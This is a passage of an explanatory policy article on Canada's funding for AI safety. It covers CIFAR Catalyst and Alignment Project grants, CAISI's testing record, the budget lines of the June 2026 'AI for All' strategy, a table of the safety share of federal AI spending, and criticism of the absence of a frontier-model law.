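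The C$1 million that Canada promised to the UK-led Alignment Project in July 2025 also goes through CIFAR. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported a total of C$29 million from all the partners, including Amazon's cloud business. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four Canadian projects that receive C$165,000 each for a year, or C$660,000 together. They may get a second year of funding, but the remaining C$340,000 would cover only two of them.

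Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta has one of the four projects, on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a tester who tries 100,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a product with ten million requests a day would fail about ten times daily. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools made for rare events, which language model testers seldom use. Jin's project uses game theory to look for guarantees about groups of agents. Linglong Kong's project studies whether corrective training can reliably fix misbehaviour that appears after release. The physicist Yonatan Kahn's project uses simulated particle data, for which the right answers are known, to study how models learn.

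A second round of Catalyst projects followed in March 2026. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes eight, all drawing on the social sciences or humanities. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will survey a representative sample of voters several times to see whether people who keep talking to the same chatbot become easier to persuade than people who talk to it once. The survey would provide something close to the evidence on long conversations that Mila's chatbot team says it lacks. Another team is testing an Indigenous model of AI governance that draws on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace.

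In the program's first 16 months, these awards total a little over C$4 million out of C$27 million. Some of the remainder supports the institutes' own staff, including those at Mila's AI Safety Studio. After CAISI's launch, Amii spent 2025 building a trust and safety team (Amii, 2026).

By a generous count, about a quarter of the C$4 million is for alignment or preventing misuse of powerful models. That share consists of the four Alignment Project grants and the Catalyst Grants to Bengio, Hadfield, McIlraith and Gauthier Gidel, who automates attacks on language models. The two largest awards went to research on dialect bias and fake evidence. Both are real problems, and Papernot and Régis had said they would start with such work, but "AI safety" in the federal accounts includes much of what Montreal's ethicists would call responsible AI.

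### What CAISI has tested

CAISI has mostly tested models jointly with other countries. It belongs to a ten-member international network of safety institutes and took part in multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and Britain. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. This is a reasonable speciality for a country with many immigrants, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language with less training data. The network published some joint results at the Paris summit in February 2025.

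CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of a named model on its own. In its first blog post, on 8 July 2026, it advised evaluators on what information to share about their tests. It has an agreement to work with Cohere on safety, but no Canadian law requires companies to let CAISI examine models before release.

The Vector Institute's study of 11 models is still the closest thing to a Canadian evaluation of leading models. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) lists it among the projects awarded in 2025, although the work began before CAISI existed.

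The government wants CAISI to do more of this. The new strategy includes money for "transparent evaluations" of AI models, which suggests that CAISI will publish its evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note from the same week, refers instead to "transparency evaluations", probably by mistake. That phrase would mean checking how open companies are about their models.

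### AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the third version of the federal strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026) gives the usual total. The items with a price add up to C$2.36 billion:

- C$700 million to help small businesses pay for computing
- C$500 million for regional programs that promote AI adoption
- C$500 million for a fund that can buy shares in Canadian AI companies
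- C$400 million for health projects and health data
- C$130 million for commercialization at the three institutes
- C$50 million for CAISI
- C$80 million for digital skills and for artists who use AI

iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reached C$2.86 billion by including a C$500 million program in which a federal bank helps small businesses finance AI tools.

The strategy also promises to raise the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200. It doesn't say what this will cost, but 70 more chairs funded at Duvenaud's level would cost about C$10 million a year, as much as CAISI's original annual budget. Whether that helps safety research depends on whom CIFAR and the institutes choose. The C$130 million for commercialization is 2.6 times CAISI's increase, and some of it will go to "founders-in-residence" who start companies. The government tells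 the institutes that they "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies", so ambitious young researchers will notice that the institutes' funder wants commercial work.

The government also plans to build a public supercomputer by 2031. Budget 2025 had already proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, C$800 million of it from earlier funding. The supercomputer could matter more to safety researchers than the grants, because academics without access to a company's computers have mostly had to test influence functions on small models. Safety researchers will have to share the machine with other scientists and businesses, and the history of the C$40 million is a reason to treat 2031 as the earliest date.

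The last promise is a Canada Trusted AI Certification program, to help people recognize trustworthy products. The government has not said who will do the testing, what standard a product must meet or when certification will begin. It plans to renew the Standards Council's AI program, which would support testing and certification. An AI product is harder to certify than a household appliance because the company may replace the underlying model a few months later, so a certificate would need to expire or cover each new version. One of the March 2026 Catalyst projects, under the economist Jesse Perla and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, is working on certifying AI for particular professional roles, such as those in health care or finance.

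### The share for safety

In the following table, safety money means any sum the federal government has earmarked for CAISI or for an organization whose main purpose is to make AI systems safe. The figures are multi-year commitments, so they don't show how much the government has paid.

| Commitment | Total (C$ million) | For safety (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First strategy, 2017 | 125 | 0 |
| Renewal, Budget 2021 | 443.8 | 0 |
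| Budget 2024 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Additions to the strategy, late 2024 | 174 | 0 |
| Public computing, Budget 2025 (new money) | 125.6 | 0 |
| AI for All, June 2026 | 2,360 | 50 |
| Subtotal | 5,628.4 | 100 |
| LawZero, September 2026 (Canada's part) | up to 150 | up to 150 |
| **Total** | **up to 5,778.4** | **up to 250** |

Without LawZero, safety gets 1.8 per cent. The share was almost the same in Budget 2024 and in AI for All, so the second C$50 million only kept pace with the rest of the spending. Including LawZero raises the share to as much as 4.3 per cent. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026) reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had described a C$150 million investment in Bengio's work. That is half of the maximum Canada and Germany have jointly promised. The table uses this figure for Canada's part and treats it as additional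 to AI for All, because none of the priced items in the strategy fits a grant to a nonprofit.

A different definition would change the result only slightly. If a quarter of CIFAR's C$208 million paid for chairs working on safety, which is probably too high, the share without LawZero would be 2.7 per cent. Leaving out all the money for computing, which safety researchers also use, would bring it to about 3.6 per cent. A narrower definition that covered only catastrophic risk would exclude most of the CIFAR grants so far, and LawZero would account for nearly all of the remaining money.

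C$100 million over several years is not much for an institute that is supposed to track new risks, support research across the country and evaluate frontier models. Still, a small share for safety research isn't necessarily wrong, because it needs fewer processors than a national computing program does and Canada has a limited number of people who could spend much more money well.

### What has followed since June

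Ottawa has made several announcements since the launch, mostly about adoption or computing. In September, Friesen (2026) reported in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* that free courses would be aimed at up to a million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers, up from the just over 3,000 teachers mentioned in the June strategy. The money for LawZero came a week later. In October, the government enlarged a regional program that helps AI companies in five sectors find customers, according to Kervin (2026) in *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies*.

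The federal budget followed on 5 November. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) reported that the budget would back 500 megawatts of Canadian computing capacity and fund digital regulation and AI governance. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, found that the largest new digital item was C$1 billion to speed up the government's own technology projects. On 25 November the ministry said it would make another announcement on computing, this time for Canadian companies that build AI (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute*, 2026).

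No public account appears to exist yet of how CAISI will spend its second C$50 million. That isn't surprising after six months, since the first Catalyst Grants took more than twice as long to appear. So the only large sum for safety since June is LawZero's.

### The critics and the minister

The Canadian Press called the strategy "light on timelines and details" on the day it appeared (CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026)). BetaKit made a similar point about the promised privacy rules. The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent, and expects AI adoption to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. But none of the actions listed under safe and trustworthy AI, including the certification program and CAISI's evaluations, has a deadline, so there is no date by which anyone could say that the safety promises had failed.

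Others object that the government puts adoption first. *Federal budget 2025*, an article in The Conversation about the previous year's budget, argued that funding was "geared chiefly toward adoption" while the government played down regulation and guardrails. The government answers, as Vector does, that people won't use systems they don't trust. Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians regard it as a threat to humanity.

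Government figures weaken the case for funding safety research as a way to increase AI adoption. Among businesses that don't use AI, 78 per cent say they can't see how it would benefit what they sell, and safer models would do little to persuade them. Training courses or subsidies would probably increase adoption more cheaply. The better reason to fund safety research is that it reduces the chance of serious harm, even if it doesn't increase adoption at all.

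The most serious complaint is that Canada has no law on frontier models. Parliament never passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. AI for All promises laws on privacy, children's safety online and chatbots, but doesn't revive the Act. For advanced models, the government relies on a voluntary 2023 code of conduct, whose signatories agree to assess risks and oversee their systems. The code had 46 signatories in December 2025, and the ministry gave the same number in June 2026.

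Officials say that existing laws on privacy, copyright, crime, and food and drugs already apply to AI. They do, and they will often be enough when someone uses AI to commit fraud or sells an unsafe medical device. But they mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, and none requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

Solomon has defended the government's record several times since the summer's incidents. On 23 September 2026 he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*), and he called its role "very leading" because of the investment in Bengio's work. In October he renewed the security partnership with Britain. In November, Jäger (2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*) reported that he had concerns about the most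 advanced systems and had said "our number one priority is Canadian safety".

His claim to lead is fair on research money, since few governments have promised so much to one independent safety organization. But that doesn't resolve the complaint about the law, because LawZero can't require a company to use its guardrail and an agreement with Britain doesn't bind OpenAI or Google.

Canada has a reason to act with partners: most frontier models come from the United States and China, and a company could respond to a strict Canadian law by delaying its products in Canada. The international stability board Solomon suggested would avoid that problem if the countries with the leading companies joined. But Canada could require an outside audit of any frontier model sold to Canadians without waiting for those countries. Illinois, with less than a third of Canada's population, made annual audits compulsory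 for the largest developers in 2026.
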